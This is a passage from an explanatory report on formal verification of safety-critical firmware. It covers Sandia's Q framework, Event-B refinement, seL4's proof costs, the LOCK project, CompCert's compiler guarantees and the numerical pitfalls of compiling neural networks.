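which means that a customer who has paid can always still get a finished coffee. Pollard and colleagues used a simpler formula in an earlier manuscript, EF (state = confirm). It means only that the machine can reach Confirm, but at least it is not true from the start.

### Contracts for the C code

The other branch of Q checks the program. A contract for a function consists of a condition p, which is assumed to hold when the function starts, and a condition q, which must then hold if it finishes. Logicians write this as {p} f {q}. QLang generates the contracts from the state machine's transitions and writes them in ACSL, a language for annotating C code.

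One contract for the coffee maker would require that if the program is in Brewing with brew equal to 2, it ends up in Ready with brew equal to 0. Suppose the programmer typed "brew <= 2" instead of "brew < 2" in the test for canceling. If the customer canceled when brew was 2, the program would go to Confirm, which would violate the contract. This is the same mistake as before, but it is in the code, so checking the model can't reveal it.

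Frama-C, an analysis tool for C, tries to prove the contracts by working backwards through the code. If brew must be at most 2 after the statement "brew = brew + 1", it must be at most 1 before. The transition applies only when brew is below 2, so the condition holds. Frama-C passes such conditions to automatic solvers, and the analyst has to intervene only when the solvers fail.

The contracts also include a claim that together they cover every case. Checking this claim could have exposed the eight missing cases in the first design of the press, unless an automatic "stay here" rule had already filled them in.

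C leaves some decisions to the compiler, which complicates the proof. Pollard and colleagues give the example of sum(foo(), bar()), where foo prints "foo" and bar prints "bar". A compiler may call either function first, so the program can print "foobar" or "barfoo". Q therefore translates the program into Clight, a simplified form of C that fixes the order of such calls and makes every int 32 bits long, and then back into ordinary C. The software engineers don't have to change how they write code.

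The translation comes from a modified version of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. CompCert translates C to Clight but not back. Sandia added the step from Clight back to C, so the compiler's proof presumably doesn't cover it. Pollard's 2024 diagram of Q no longer includes the Clight step.

### Readings from hardware

A controller also reads sensors and switches devices on. In C, programmers mark a variable as "volatile" if something outside the program, such as a sensor, can change it at any moment. Contracts can't easily describe such variables because a contract only compares the program's state before and after a function call. If the press program reads the guard sensor in the middle of a function, the sensor's value at the end may differ from the value the program used.

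Q solves this with ghost variables, which exist only in the proof. Programmers must put every hardware access into its own function. The contract for a function that reads one byte states that the result is between 0 and 255, that a ghost counter goes up by one, and that the result matches the corresponding entry in a list of all readings. Other contracts can then refer to the reading that the program received.

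Frama-C takes these hardware contracts as axioms without proving them, which Pollard and colleagues acknowledge is an opportunity for mistakes. Their own example may contain one, because it connects the result and the listed reading with the symbol for "if and only if" instead of "equals". Applied to numbers, "if and only if" requires only that both be zero or both be nonzero, so a result of 3 would match a listed reading of 200.

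That slip is harmless because an axiom that is too weak can only make proofs fail, but one that is too strong is dangerous. If the contract stated that the press's guard sensor reads "closed" only when the guard is closed, Frama-C could prove the press safe even though the real sensor sometimes sticks.

### Why a property of the model holds for the program

To connect the two branches, the analyst supplies a map that pairs each state of the model with a condition on the program's variables. The model's Brewing state might correspond to "state == 2", which many program states satisfy because the other variables can have any values. The analyst also lists which events count as observable, mainly hardware reads and writes, and where each occurs in the code.

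A program needs many small steps to carry out one transition of the model. Q treats the steps in between as silent, so the model can stand still while the program takes them. These are the stuttering steps that made refinement possible for the waveform generator. Let R be the set of matching pairs of a program state p and a model state q. The proof has to show that if p and q match and the program takes an observable step α from p to p′, then there is a model state q′ such that

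q —τ\* α τ\*→ q′ and (p′, q′) ∈ R,

where τ\* means any number of silent steps. In other words, the model can always do what the program just did, and the two still match afterwards. This is called a weak simulation.

The program and the model start in matching states, and every step keeps them matched, so by induction every observable history of the program is also a possible history of the model. If no history of the model breaks a "never" requirement, no history of the program does either.

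The program also has to be safe in combination with its surroundings. Let P, Q and E be the specifications of the program, the model and the environment. Because Q allows each part to stand still while another moves, running two parts side by side simply means that both specifications hold. The simulation shows that P implies Q. It follows that

P ∧ E implies Q ∧ E,

so a "never" property that NuSMV proves for the model in its environment also holds for the program in that environment. The environment can do anything that the hardware contracts allow. In the press, that would include an operator who pushes the buttons in any order and at any time.

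The guard of the press can open between two readings, so the requirement an engineer can prove is that the ram drives only if the latest reading was "closed".

### Only the "never" half

The argument doesn't work for requirements that something eventually happens. NuSMV can prove such a requirement for the model, but Pollard and colleagues explain that carrying the result over to the C code would need an assumption of fairness, meaning roughly that each part eventually gets its turn. They left this for future work.

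An example that Armstrong and Hulette use for a different purpose shows how a system can get stuck without violating any "never" requirement. Two machines are supposed to move together, and each may move only while the other is in its starting state. If the first machine moves alone, it leaves its starting state, and the second can never move. This can't happen in hardware, where a clock makes both machines move at once.

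The contracts have a similar gap. They apply only to functions that finish, so a function stuck in an endless loop satisfies every contract. Sandia deals with this through a coding rule. According to Pollard, the main program waits for messages in an infinite loop and calls a handler for each one, and the handlers must not contain loops. Q can then list and check every path through a handler, although ten yes-or-no branches in a row can produce 1,024 paths.

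For a nuclear weapon, Q therefore supports the "never" requirement much better than the "always" requirement, which depends more on testing.

### Size and other limits

Before checking a model, QLang "flattens" it, replacing all the parallel and nested machines with one large machine. The coffee maker's three states and the customer's two become six. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parallel machines, and the resulting files can reach many gigabytes. Pollard and colleagues report that this growth is often a problem with more than two or three parallel machines. They kept the method because it is simple, which makes them more confident that QLang does it correctly.

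For large models, analysts split the system into parts by hand. They prove that each part works if its neighbors behave in a certain way, then prove that the neighbors do behave that way. Tracking these assumptions is laborious, and the team was looking into automating it.

The C code also has to follow the state machine's structure closely, and each function may access the hardware at most once. These rules make Q unsuitable for most existing software. Sandia can impose them because its analysts work closely with the programmers. Morris Wright and colleagues consider such rules unavoidable because no technique can verify every program.

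Pollard lists further difficulties, including code that manipulates individual bits, limited support for floating-point numbers, and the effort of interpreting automatically generated proof conditions that fail.

Q is part of the trusted base. Pollard and colleagues have defined the meaning of QSpec diagrams in Coq, but in 2022 it was still an open question whether QLang follows that definition. In 2024, Pollard reported that the team had proved some parts in Coq and still wanted a formal proof of the refinement argument.

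### Proving the code in Coq

Sandia also uses a second method for firmware that relies less on unproved tools. As Morris Wright and colleagues describe it, engineers write a detailed specification of a component in Coq and prove there that the specification meets the requirements. They then prove that the C code matches the specification, using the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a set of rules for reasoning about C programs. The rules are proved in Coq, based on CompCert's definition of C.

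With this method, nobody has to trust NuSMV, Frama-C or the automatic solvers. But a person has to build most of the proof, and a small change to the code can break it. Pollard and colleagues developed Q because they lacked the time and resources for such proofs. They planned to have Q generate proof conditions for VST as well, which would combine the two methods.

Work on the tools behind Q may also narrow the difference. Frama-C passes its conditions to the solvers through the program Why3. The team's web page at Sandia National Laboratories, *Digital Foundations & Mathematics*, lists a 2024 paper by Cohen and Johnson-Freyd that formalizes the core of Why3's logic in Coq.

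### Event-B and the University of Southampton

Q flattens a finished model, but an engineer could also prove a requirement on an early, simpler version and add detail later. Sandia has worked on this approach with the University of Southampton, using Event-B, the refinement method that Grant and Evans applied to the Score processor.

*Refinement of Statecharts with Run-to-Completion Semantics* (Morris, Snook and colleagues, 2018) uses an intrusion alarm as its example. A chip sends messages to set up a buzzer and a sensor, waits 50 milliseconds and starts normal operation. The requirement is that the message system is idle once normal operation has begun. The first model has no message system. The second adds one with two states, "idle" and "sending", which is enough to prove the requirement. The third breaks each message into bytes, and the engineers don't have to prove the requirement again.

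Engineers' diagrams usually follow a rule called run to completion, which complicates refinement. After an outside event, the controller must take every step that has become possible before it responds to the next event. Suppose the press responds to an opening guard by stopping the ram and then sounding an alarm. A more detailed version might sound the alarm only during working hours. At night, the response ends once the ram stops, so the controller is ready for the next event sooner than the simple version allows. The detailed version is therefore not a valid refinement, even though it only adds a condition.

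Morris and colleagues solved this by letting the simple model end its response early at any time. That makes it a valid abstraction again, but then nobody can prove that the alarm ever sounds. A follow-up paper by Morris, Snook and colleagues, *Refinement and Verification of Responsive Control Systems*, therefore lets the engineer mark a step as final. After that, nobody may add conditions to the step, and the controller has to take it whenever it can.

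The follow-up paper also deals with requirements that are briefly false. If a controller must leave a state when the guard opens, there is always a moment when the guard is open and the controller has not yet left. Morris and colleagues weaken the requirement to "the guard is closed, or the controller is still responding". Automatic provers can handle this version, but it does not limit how long the response takes.

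A model checker separately verifies that the response eventually happens, assuming that other parts of the system keep getting a turn to run. Morris, Snook and Hoang (2022) also outline a proof that a response can't get stuck or go on forever. The published examples are research models, not weapon components.

### Generating a correct model

With Q, an engineer draws a complete state machine, then checks and repairs it until it passes. *Synthesis of Correct Digital Controller Models from Specifications by Model Transformation*, a Sandia report by Smith, proposes instead giving the computer a rough sketch of the machine and a list of requirements, and letting it work out the missing conditions. *Deductive Model Refinement*, by Smith and Nedunuri, explains the method using the example of a buffer for data packets.

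Between 0 and 4 packets arrive at each tick, and nobody controls how many. The controller can raise or lower the outflow by one packet per tick, up to a maximum of 4. The buffer must never hold more than 20 packets. A controller that waits until the buffer is nearly full will fail, because it can't raise the outflow fast enough. Suppose the outflow is 0 and packets arrive at the maximum rate:

| Tick | Outflow | Packets, starting with 10 | Packets, starting with 11 |
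|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 17 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 21 |

With an outflow of 0, the real limit is therefore 10 packets, not 20. The tool finds such limits by repeating two steps. It removes every control decision that could lead to a forbidden state if the environment did its worst, then forbids every state in which no decision is left. After four rounds nothing changes any more, and the conditions it has found include

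packets − 4 × outflow ≤ 10.

The prototype took a few seconds. The model it produces meets the requirements by construction, so there is no need to check them afterwards.

Synthesis doesn't help with requirements that nobody wrote down, and Smith's tool handles only "never" requirements so far. The tool is a research prototype, although Smith reports that some of its examples reflect problems that designers face.

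The method produces a model, so somebody still has to write the C code and prove that it matches the model. Morris Wright and colleagues expect that engineers would have to change even tool-generated code to meet limits on size and speed, and then repair the proof.

### Use at Sandia

Pollard and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Q had "industrial use-cases at Sandia". They say a team of about ten people used it with several small groups of designers and programmers on several embedded systems, which they do not name.

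In 2023, Morris Wright and colleagues presented this workflow as Sandia's current way of verifying firmware for nuclear weapon components, and cited the paper on Q. They add a step that wasn't necessary for the coffee maker. A weapon has one specification for the whole system and a more detailed one for each device, and the analysts use NuSMV and MC3, a model checker developed at Sandia, to prove that each device specification refines the system specification.

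Q is therefore a method for real components, and the best documented one in Sandia's public work on software. But the public documents do not report which components it has verified, how many requirements passed, how long the proofs took or what errors they found. The published demonstrations are all illustrations. *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, by Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues, describes a fiscal year 2019 trial of the workflow on example models and code. Some of the examples deliberately violated their requirements, to confirm that the tools would detect the violations.

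By June 2024, Q had about six developers and a second version, written in the programming language Haskell instead of OCaml. Pollard said then that Sandia was making it open source, which would let outsiders test it on their own programs. The team's web page, last updated in April 2025, offers MC3 and two other tools as open source, but not Q.

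## The seL4 operating system and the cost of proof

The most detailed cost figures for a large proof about C code come from seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers in Sydney proved correct in 2009. In *Oses for High Consequence Applications; Might SeL4 benefit Nuclear Weapons?* (2022), Sandia researcher Noah Evans considered whether seL4 would suit Sandia's controllers.

### Why a controller might need an operating system

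Evans used a CubeSat, a small satellite with three simple processors, as an unclassified stand-in for Sandia's systems. The satellite's hypothetical firmware is a single loop that counts clock cycles and starts each task at the right moment. Whenever engineers add a task, they have to show that it doesn't make any other task miss a deadline. Ten tasks form 45 pairs that could interfere, and an eleventh task adds ten more.

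An operating system would handle the timing and run each task as a separate process, so engineers could prove properties of one process at a time. Evans was interested in seL4 because its proofs already existed.

### What the proof covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage any other part of the system. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible. It manages memory, processor time and messages, and leaves files and nearly all device drivers to ordinary processes.

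*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof by refinement in the proof assistant Isabelle. An abstract specification defines what each kernel operation does, and an executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. One proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and a second shows that the C code refines the executable one. Later proofs show that the machine code matches the C on some processors, and that no process can change or learn another's data without permission, though the proofs do not rule out leaks through timing.

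The trusted base includes the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, and a few hundred lines of assembly code. According to the seL4 project's website, the verified code has had no functional correctness defects since 2009, while developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified kernel code.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports how this isolation protected a Boeing unmanned helicopter. In 2013, a team of professional attackers gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it. Engineers then rebuilt its software around seL4. During a 2017 flight, attacks from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

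### What it cost

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof has about 200,000 lines. Klein and colleagues break down the effort as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving the first refinement | 8 |
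| Proving the second refinement | 3 |

The seL4 proof took 20.5 person-years, over nine times the effort of developing the kernel, and 44 percent of the proof effort went into reusable tools. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving a similar new kernel would take 6 person-years. They put the total cost at $362 per line of code, or $127 per line for a similar project. An industry rule of thumb for conventional high-level certification, which gives less assurance, is $1,000 per line.

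Other publications give different totals for seL4. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years, which is close to the table's total without the tools. *HybridProver* (2025) gives 30, which matches none of the team's own figures.

The first refinement led to about 500 changes in the specifications, about half of them to fix errors in the design or algorithms. The second refinement uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before it began.

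Evans estimated that verifying an operating system together with its hardware would take 10 to 20 person-years, but his slides do not show how he reached that figure. The range roughly matches the effort for seL4 with and without the tools counted, although seL4's figures include no hardware verification. He said this much work had made such proofs impractical for anyone without billions of dollars to spend, and that reusable proofs were changing that. But at seL4's rate of about $139,000 per person-year, even 20 person-years would cost under $3 million. Sandia spent nine person-years on developing the SSP alone. Finding people who can do the proofs may be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

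### Changing verified code

A proof also makes later changes more expensive, though the amount varies enormously. Klein and colleagues give these examples:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to make it | Effort to prove it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing operations | 1 day | About a week or less |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
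| Single-use permissions to answer a message | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The last change affected less than 5 percent of the code but required a lot of proof work. The kernel now had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that much of the proof relied on. The work needed to re-verify the kernel after a change depends more on the number of invariants broken than on the number of lines changed.

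By 2021, the seL4 proof had grown to a million lines and covered three processor architectures and additional security properties (Klein and Kolanski, *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, 2021). Klein and Kolanski limit the work of maintaining it by hiding details, for example by keeping facts about a particular processor out of the general proofs. AI agents may reduce this work much further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), they updated the proofs of another kernel in a median of 35 minutes per new version.

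### The LOCK project

LOCK was a secure operating system that a US government program developed from 1987 to 1992. Its main requirement was never to leak classified data to users without the right clearance. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Richard Smith (2001) analyzed the project's audited time records. Developing the security-critical software took 64,448 hours, and the formal assurance tasks added 37,581 hours, or 58 percent.

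This is far below seL4's ninefold increase, mainly because LOCK's team proved only that the design met the security policy, not that the code followed the design. They had also tried to specify the code formally, but the specifications became too complex for the tools of the late 1980s. Smith thinks the 58 percent may somewhat overstate the extra work, because the baseline omits shared work such as system testing. On the other hand, LOCK never went through the full government evaluation that the formal work was meant to support.

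The formal tasks found 68 percent of the flaws that the team detected in the mechanism separating security levels. But in a 90-day study of LOCK's successor, a mail gateway, only 24 of the about 205 flaws that developers and testers reported concerned that mechanism. Smith writes that LOCK was too unreliable for serious use and that extensive testing made the successor usable. The formal work had addressed a "never" requirement, but nobody had formalized the "always" requirement that the crashes violated.

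### Cost per line of code

The table below assumes 1,800 working hours per person-year. It also includes two other large proofs, one of CompCert, the verified compiler from which Sandia took part of Q, and one of CertiKOS, a verified operating system. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the sizes of CompCert and its proof, and HybridProver gives the figures for CertiKOS.

| Project | What the proof is about | Lines of proof per line of code | Hours per line of code |
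|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, with tools | C code | 23 | 4.2 |
| seL4, without tools | C code | Not separated | 2.4 |
| seL4, estimate for a repeat | C code | Not estimated | 1.2 |
| CertiKOS | C and assembly code | Not given | 0.8 |
| CompCert | Compiler code | 5 | Not calculated |
| LOCK | Design only | 0.3 | 0.3 |

HybridProver puts CompCert at six person-years, but this may not refer to the version with the published line counts.

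By these ratios, seL4 took 13 times as much effort per line as LOCK, but a line of LOCK's code could contain any mistake that the design did not rule out. The ratios also depend on which lines count. Dividing seL4's effort by the 7,500 verified lines instead of all 8,700 raises it from 4.2 to 4.9 hours per line. Improving the code can also raise the ratio. An invariant from the proof let seL4's developers shorten an optimization from about 20 lines to one, which left fewer lines to divide the effort by.

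### Simple machines with many requirements

Small systems are cheaper to verify partly because effort grows faster than size. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs in which the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. If a system splits into ten independent parts, each with a statement one-tenth as long, the total proof shrinks to

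10 × (1/10)² = 1/10

of its original size. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* concludes that operating systems should consist of small modules with simple specifications. The saving depends on keeping the modules from interfering with each other, which is what Evans wanted a kernel for.

The same rule makes it risky to estimate the effort of verifying a small controller from seL4's average. Scaling the 6-person-year estimate down to 1,000 lines gives about eight months of work if effort is proportional to size, but only one month if effort grows with the square of size. The one-month figure assumes that the statement to be proved shrinks along with the code. The controllers that Armstrong and colleagues compare to dishwashers have many requirements, so a short program can still need a long statement.

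Each requirement can also add invariants, and every rule of the machine must preserve every invariant. The press has 14 rules once its missing cases are repaired, so one invariant takes 14 checks and 50 invariants take 700. Most of these checks are trivial, but the difficult ones may need further invariants. In seL4's first refinement, 80 percent of the effort went into establishing invariants.

The effort also depends on the type of requirement. Proving that processes cannot change each other's data without permission took 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove it about the abstract specification and refinement guaranteed that it also held for the code. Proving that processes cannot learn each other's data took 40.7 person-months, because ordinary refinement does not preserve secrecy. For example, the specification of the press might allow a status light to be either on or off in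 Idle. A program that turned the light on only when a secret code was in memory would obey the specification but reveal something about the secret code. The seL4 team had to remove such choices from its specification and then repair the earlier proofs.

These figures are a reason to use Sandia's existing Coq method for a controller with many requirements. In that method, engineers prove that a specification meets the requirements and then match the code to the specification.

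### Hardware that is too small

The controllers that Evans describes usually run at 5 to 10 MHz and have about 100 kilobytes of storage for the programs they start from. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a verified kernel for 64-bit RISC-V processors at about 66 kilobytes, which would leave a third of the storage for everything else. The version for 32-bit Arm processors is 141 kilobytes and would not fit.

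The decisive problem is that Sandia's processors have no memory management unit (MMU), and Evans says the chips have no room for one. An MMU translates every address a process uses into a physical location, using tables that the kernel controls. A process cannot reach another process's memory unless its tables include that memory. seL4's design relies on this translation, and its developers write that using the kernel without an MMU makes little sense.

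He also objects that an MMU makes timing less predictable, because translating an address takes longer when the necessary table entry is not cached. seL4 may also be too slow. Klein and colleagues calculated that it could take up to 481 microseconds to respond to an interrupt on a 532 MHz processor, or about 256,000 clock cycles. At 10 MHz, that many cycles would take 26 milliseconds, longer than the press's ten-millisecond tick. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds and slow processors spend fewer cycles waiting for memory.

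### Proofs in place of an MMU

Evans considered eChronos, a much smaller operating system that needs no MMU, but it does not isolate processes and its set of processes is fixed in advance. He proposed instead to let all processes share one set of addresses and to prove that each stays within its own part. If a process owns a block of memory that starts at "base", every address a that it reads or writes must satisfy

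base ≤ a < base + size.

For example, the press might have a display process that owns 1,000 bytes starting at address 2,000. If it stores character number i at address 2,000 + i, the engineer has to prove that i is always between 0 and 999. If every process has such a proof, and the kernel never passes on data or access that it shouldn't, the processes are isolated without an MMU.

The disadvantage of having no MMU is that every process needs a proof. A bug in the display process, for example, could corrupt the memory of the kernel or of the process that controls the ram. An MMU would prevent this, so the display could remain unverified. In the forum discussion *Why not eChronos?*, one of seL4's developers explains that guarantees about a kernel without memory protection depend on the other code behaving well. Sandia is better placed than most to meet this condition because it writes its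 own firmware.

Evans also suggested adding segmentation, an older and simpler form of hardware protection that checks each memory access against the start and length of a block. Segmentation would limit the number of processes to the number of segments, but it could still confine a process after damage that invalidates the proofs.

His talk proposes a design, but he reports no completed isolation proof and names no weapon component. He also leaves open how many segments a processor should have and how to divide them among processes. Such small processors seem to lack a verified kernel more because of priorities than technical difficulty. In the forum discussion, a seL4 developer says that verifying one would mostly repeat work already done for seL4, so it had little appeal as research. The developer adds that many of the team could be persuaded to do it for enough money.

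## Compiling weapon firmware with CompCert and compiling neural networks

seL4's proofs reach the machine code on some processors, but most proofs about C programs, including those in Sandia's Q Framework, are about the C text. A processor can't run C. A compiler first has to translate it into machine instructions, called the binary. If the compiler makes a mistake, the proof is about a different program from the one in the device.

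A compiler error can be as small as one wrong comparison. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, whose compiled code treated 1 > 255 as true when the two numbers had different types. If the press program compared a sensor reading with a limit in this way, an engineer could correctly prove that the C code never drives the ram above the limit, yet the compiled program would still do so.

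### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines this property in terms of observable behavior, which means a program's inputs and outputs in order, plus whether it finishes, runs forever or crashes. Let S be the source program, T the compiled program, and S ⇓ B mean that S can run with behavior B. Whenever the compiler produces T without reporting an error,

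S safe ⇒ (for every B, T ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B).

If the source program never does anything undefined, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. It may have fewer possible behaviors than the source program, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to call two functions.

A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts useful programs.

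The condition "S safe" matters because the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as following a null pointer, and allows a compiled program to do anything after one of them. Yang and colleagues give an example from Google's Native Client, which was meant to confine untrusted code. After a routine cleanup, the source code shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. Because this is undefined, the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing.

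CompCert gives a definite meaning to some operations that the standard leaves undefined, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large. It still treats writing past the end of an array as an error. If the press's display routine did that, the theorem would promise nothing about the program, including the part that controls the ram. An engineer therefore has to prove two things about the source code, that it meets its specification and that it never does anything undefined. Leroy writes S ⊨ Spec for both together, and the theorem then gives

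S ⊨ Spec ⇒ T ⊨ Spec.

This also works for requirements that something eventually happens, which Q cannot carry over from its model to the C code. But the CompCert manual excludes execution time and memory use from observable behavior. If the press has to react within ten milliseconds, someone must check that separately on the binary.

### One pass of the compiler

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, each with its own proof. Early passes allow any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots inside it. The register allocation pass has to make variables share registers without losing a value that the program still needs.

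Suppose the press program uses five temporary variables, a to e, and the processor has two registers. The compiler puts a, c and e in register 1, and b and d in register 2. In the example below, the operator is pressing both buttons and the guard is open. A variable is "live" if the program may still read its current value.

| Step | Live afterwards | Values in the source program | Register 1 | Register 2 |
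|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = left button | a | a=1 | 1 | unused |
| b = right button | a, b | a=1, b=1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = a ∧ b | c | a=1, b=1, c=1 | 1 | 1 |
| d = guard closed | c, d | a=1, b=1, c=1, d=0 | 1 | 0 |
| e = c ∧ d | e | a=1, b=1, c=1, d=0, e=0 | 0 | 0 |
| drive = e | none | unchanged | 0 | 0 |

The proof needs a relation that says when a state of the source program matches a state of the compiled one. The obvious choice is that every variable equals the contents of its register. This fails at the fourth step, where b is 1 but register 2 holds 0. The failure is harmless because nothing reads b again. Leroy therefore requires a match only for live variables. With R(x) for the value of variable x, φ(x) for its register and R′ for the registers' contents, the relation is

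R(x) = R′(φ(x)) for every variable x that is live at this point.

It also requires both programs to be at the same point in the code, with the same contents in memory. The rest is a simulation proof like Q's, but in the other direction. In Q the model has to reproduce every step of the program. Here the proof checks, for each kind of instruction, that the compiled program reproduces the source's step and ends in a matching state.

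Proving that the compiled program can do what the source program does would not normally rule out other behaviors. CompCert's proof rules them out because the compiled program is deterministic. It has only one behavior for given inputs, which must therefore match the source program's.

Choosing the registers is hard, and CompCert leaves it to an unproved program. A small proved program then checks the result and stops the compilation if two variables that are needed at the same time share a register. If c and d had shared a register, reading the guard would have overwritten the result for the buttons. The ram would then have driven whenever the guard was closed, even if nobody was touching the buttons.

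Leroy reports that the whole proof development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler makes up 14 percent of those lines and the proof of its correctness 76 percent. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that the development had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years by 2011.

### Where testers found bugs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Csmith's programs avoid undefined behavior, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong.

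Researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, both widely used compilers. Every compiler, including several that companies use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Turning off optimization is a common precaution, but 23 of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even then.

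Six of the CompCert bugs silently produced wrong code. All six were in the unproved front end, which prepares the C text for the proved passes. Two other bugs occurred because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction, and CompCert inserted a larger number. The proof applied only to the processor as described. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

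Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith and found no wrong-code bugs in its proved optimization passes, though they had found bugs in the same part of every other compiler they tested. This is good evidence that the proof has practical value, but the 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which makes up most of a neural network's computation.

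Comparing outputs works only if compilers rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment was a reason to doubt this, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most bugs are in passes that work on a compiler's internal representation, which differs a lot between compilers.

### Sandia's firmware

Morris Wright and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Sandia uses CompCert to guarantee that the binary of weapon firmware refines its C code. They added that this guarantee does not cover the linker, the preprocessor or the C library.

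The preprocessor edits the C text before the compiler reads it, for example by replacing the name WAIT_LIMIT with the number 3. The linker joins separately compiled parts and gives each an address, much like the class loader of the Sandia Secure Processor. The C library contains standard routines, such as one that copies a block of memory. Another compiler may have compiled the library, but according to CompCert's documentation, the guarantee covers only programs that CompCert has compiled as a whole.

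According to the current CompCert manual, about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct. The manual recommends Valex, a commercial tool that partly makes up for the unproved assembler and linker by comparing the finished executable with CompCert's output. Morris Wright and colleagues do not mention whether Sandia uses Valex.

The tools also have to use the same definition of C. Leroy considers the formal definition of the language perhaps the most delicate part of the trusted base. If Frama-C proves a property under one definition and CompCert compiles under another, the binary can violate the property even if each tool is correct under its own definition. Sandia's proofs in Coq avoid this problem because they use CompCert's definition.

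Sandia's statement concerns real components but does not name them or describe any results. More detail is public about civil aircraft. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. For the first time, a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler toward the certification of critical flight software. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests on the binary.

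Programs compiled with CompCert run about 10 percent slower than those compiled with GCC at basic optimization. The difference is larger for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic, because CompCert does not yet optimize loops. Neural networks are mostly matrix arithmetic, and their developers normally use other compilers.

### From a trained network to a chip

A trained network exists inside a training framework, such as PyTorch or Keras, on a large computer. Getting it onto a small chip usually takes four steps.

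*Export* writes the network to a file as a graph of operations with their weights, commonly in the ONNX format. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) notes that ONNX's definitions sometimes lack critical details, such as what happens when a result is too large for its number format. A signed 8-bit integer can hold at most 127, so 127 + 1 could become −128, stay at 127 or cause an error.

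*Operator fusion* merges neighboring operations so that the chip doesn't have to store the results in between. If one operation computes 3x + 1 and the next doubles its input and adds 5, the compiler can replace both with 6x + 7.

*Quantization* replaces the weights with less precise numbers, often small integers. If one unit stands for 0.01, a weight of 0.374 is stored as 37, which represents 0.37. This saves memory and time. It also changes, by design, the function that the network computes, which an ordinary compiler must never do.

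*Code generation* produces C code or instructions for a particular chip. It sets the order of the individual calculations and divides them among the chip's processing units.

### The same behavior, within a tolerance

The order matters because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. In this format,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1, but

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0.

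In the second line, the sum in parentheses should be −99,999,999. The format can't represent that number, so it rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

Each unit of a network may add up thousands of products. A parallel chip splits the sum into parts, and the result depends slightly on the split. Engineers could require the training framework's exact order, but Valot and colleagues consider this very demanding, since the framework's own calculations depend on its version and hardware. The usual alternative is to accept any output within a small distance ε of the original.

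A tolerance is a much weaker guarantee than CompCert's exact preservation, which holds through any number of passes. Errors within a tolerance add up, so ten passes that each change the output by at most 0.001 can together change it by 0.01.

A small difference can also change a decision. Suppose a network scores each image from a camera on the press for whether it shows a hand, and the press stops if the score is 0.5 or more. If an image scores 0.5000002 in the training framework and 0.4999999 on the chip, the scores differ by less than a millionth, but the press stops only in the first case. A tolerance of ε guarantees the same decision only if the original score is more than ε away from 0.5.

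*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a small rounding error made a program's results with and without PyTorch's compiler differ by 1. The program turned scores into probabilities, added them up and rounded the sum down. Probabilities add up to 1, so the compiler replaced the sum with 1. Without the compiler, rounding errors can make the sum slightly less than 1, which rounds down to 0. The compiler's answer is mathematically correct, but PyTorch's developers confirmed it as a bug because it differs from the uncompiled program's result. Anyone who wants to prove such an optimization correct must first decide which answer counts as right.

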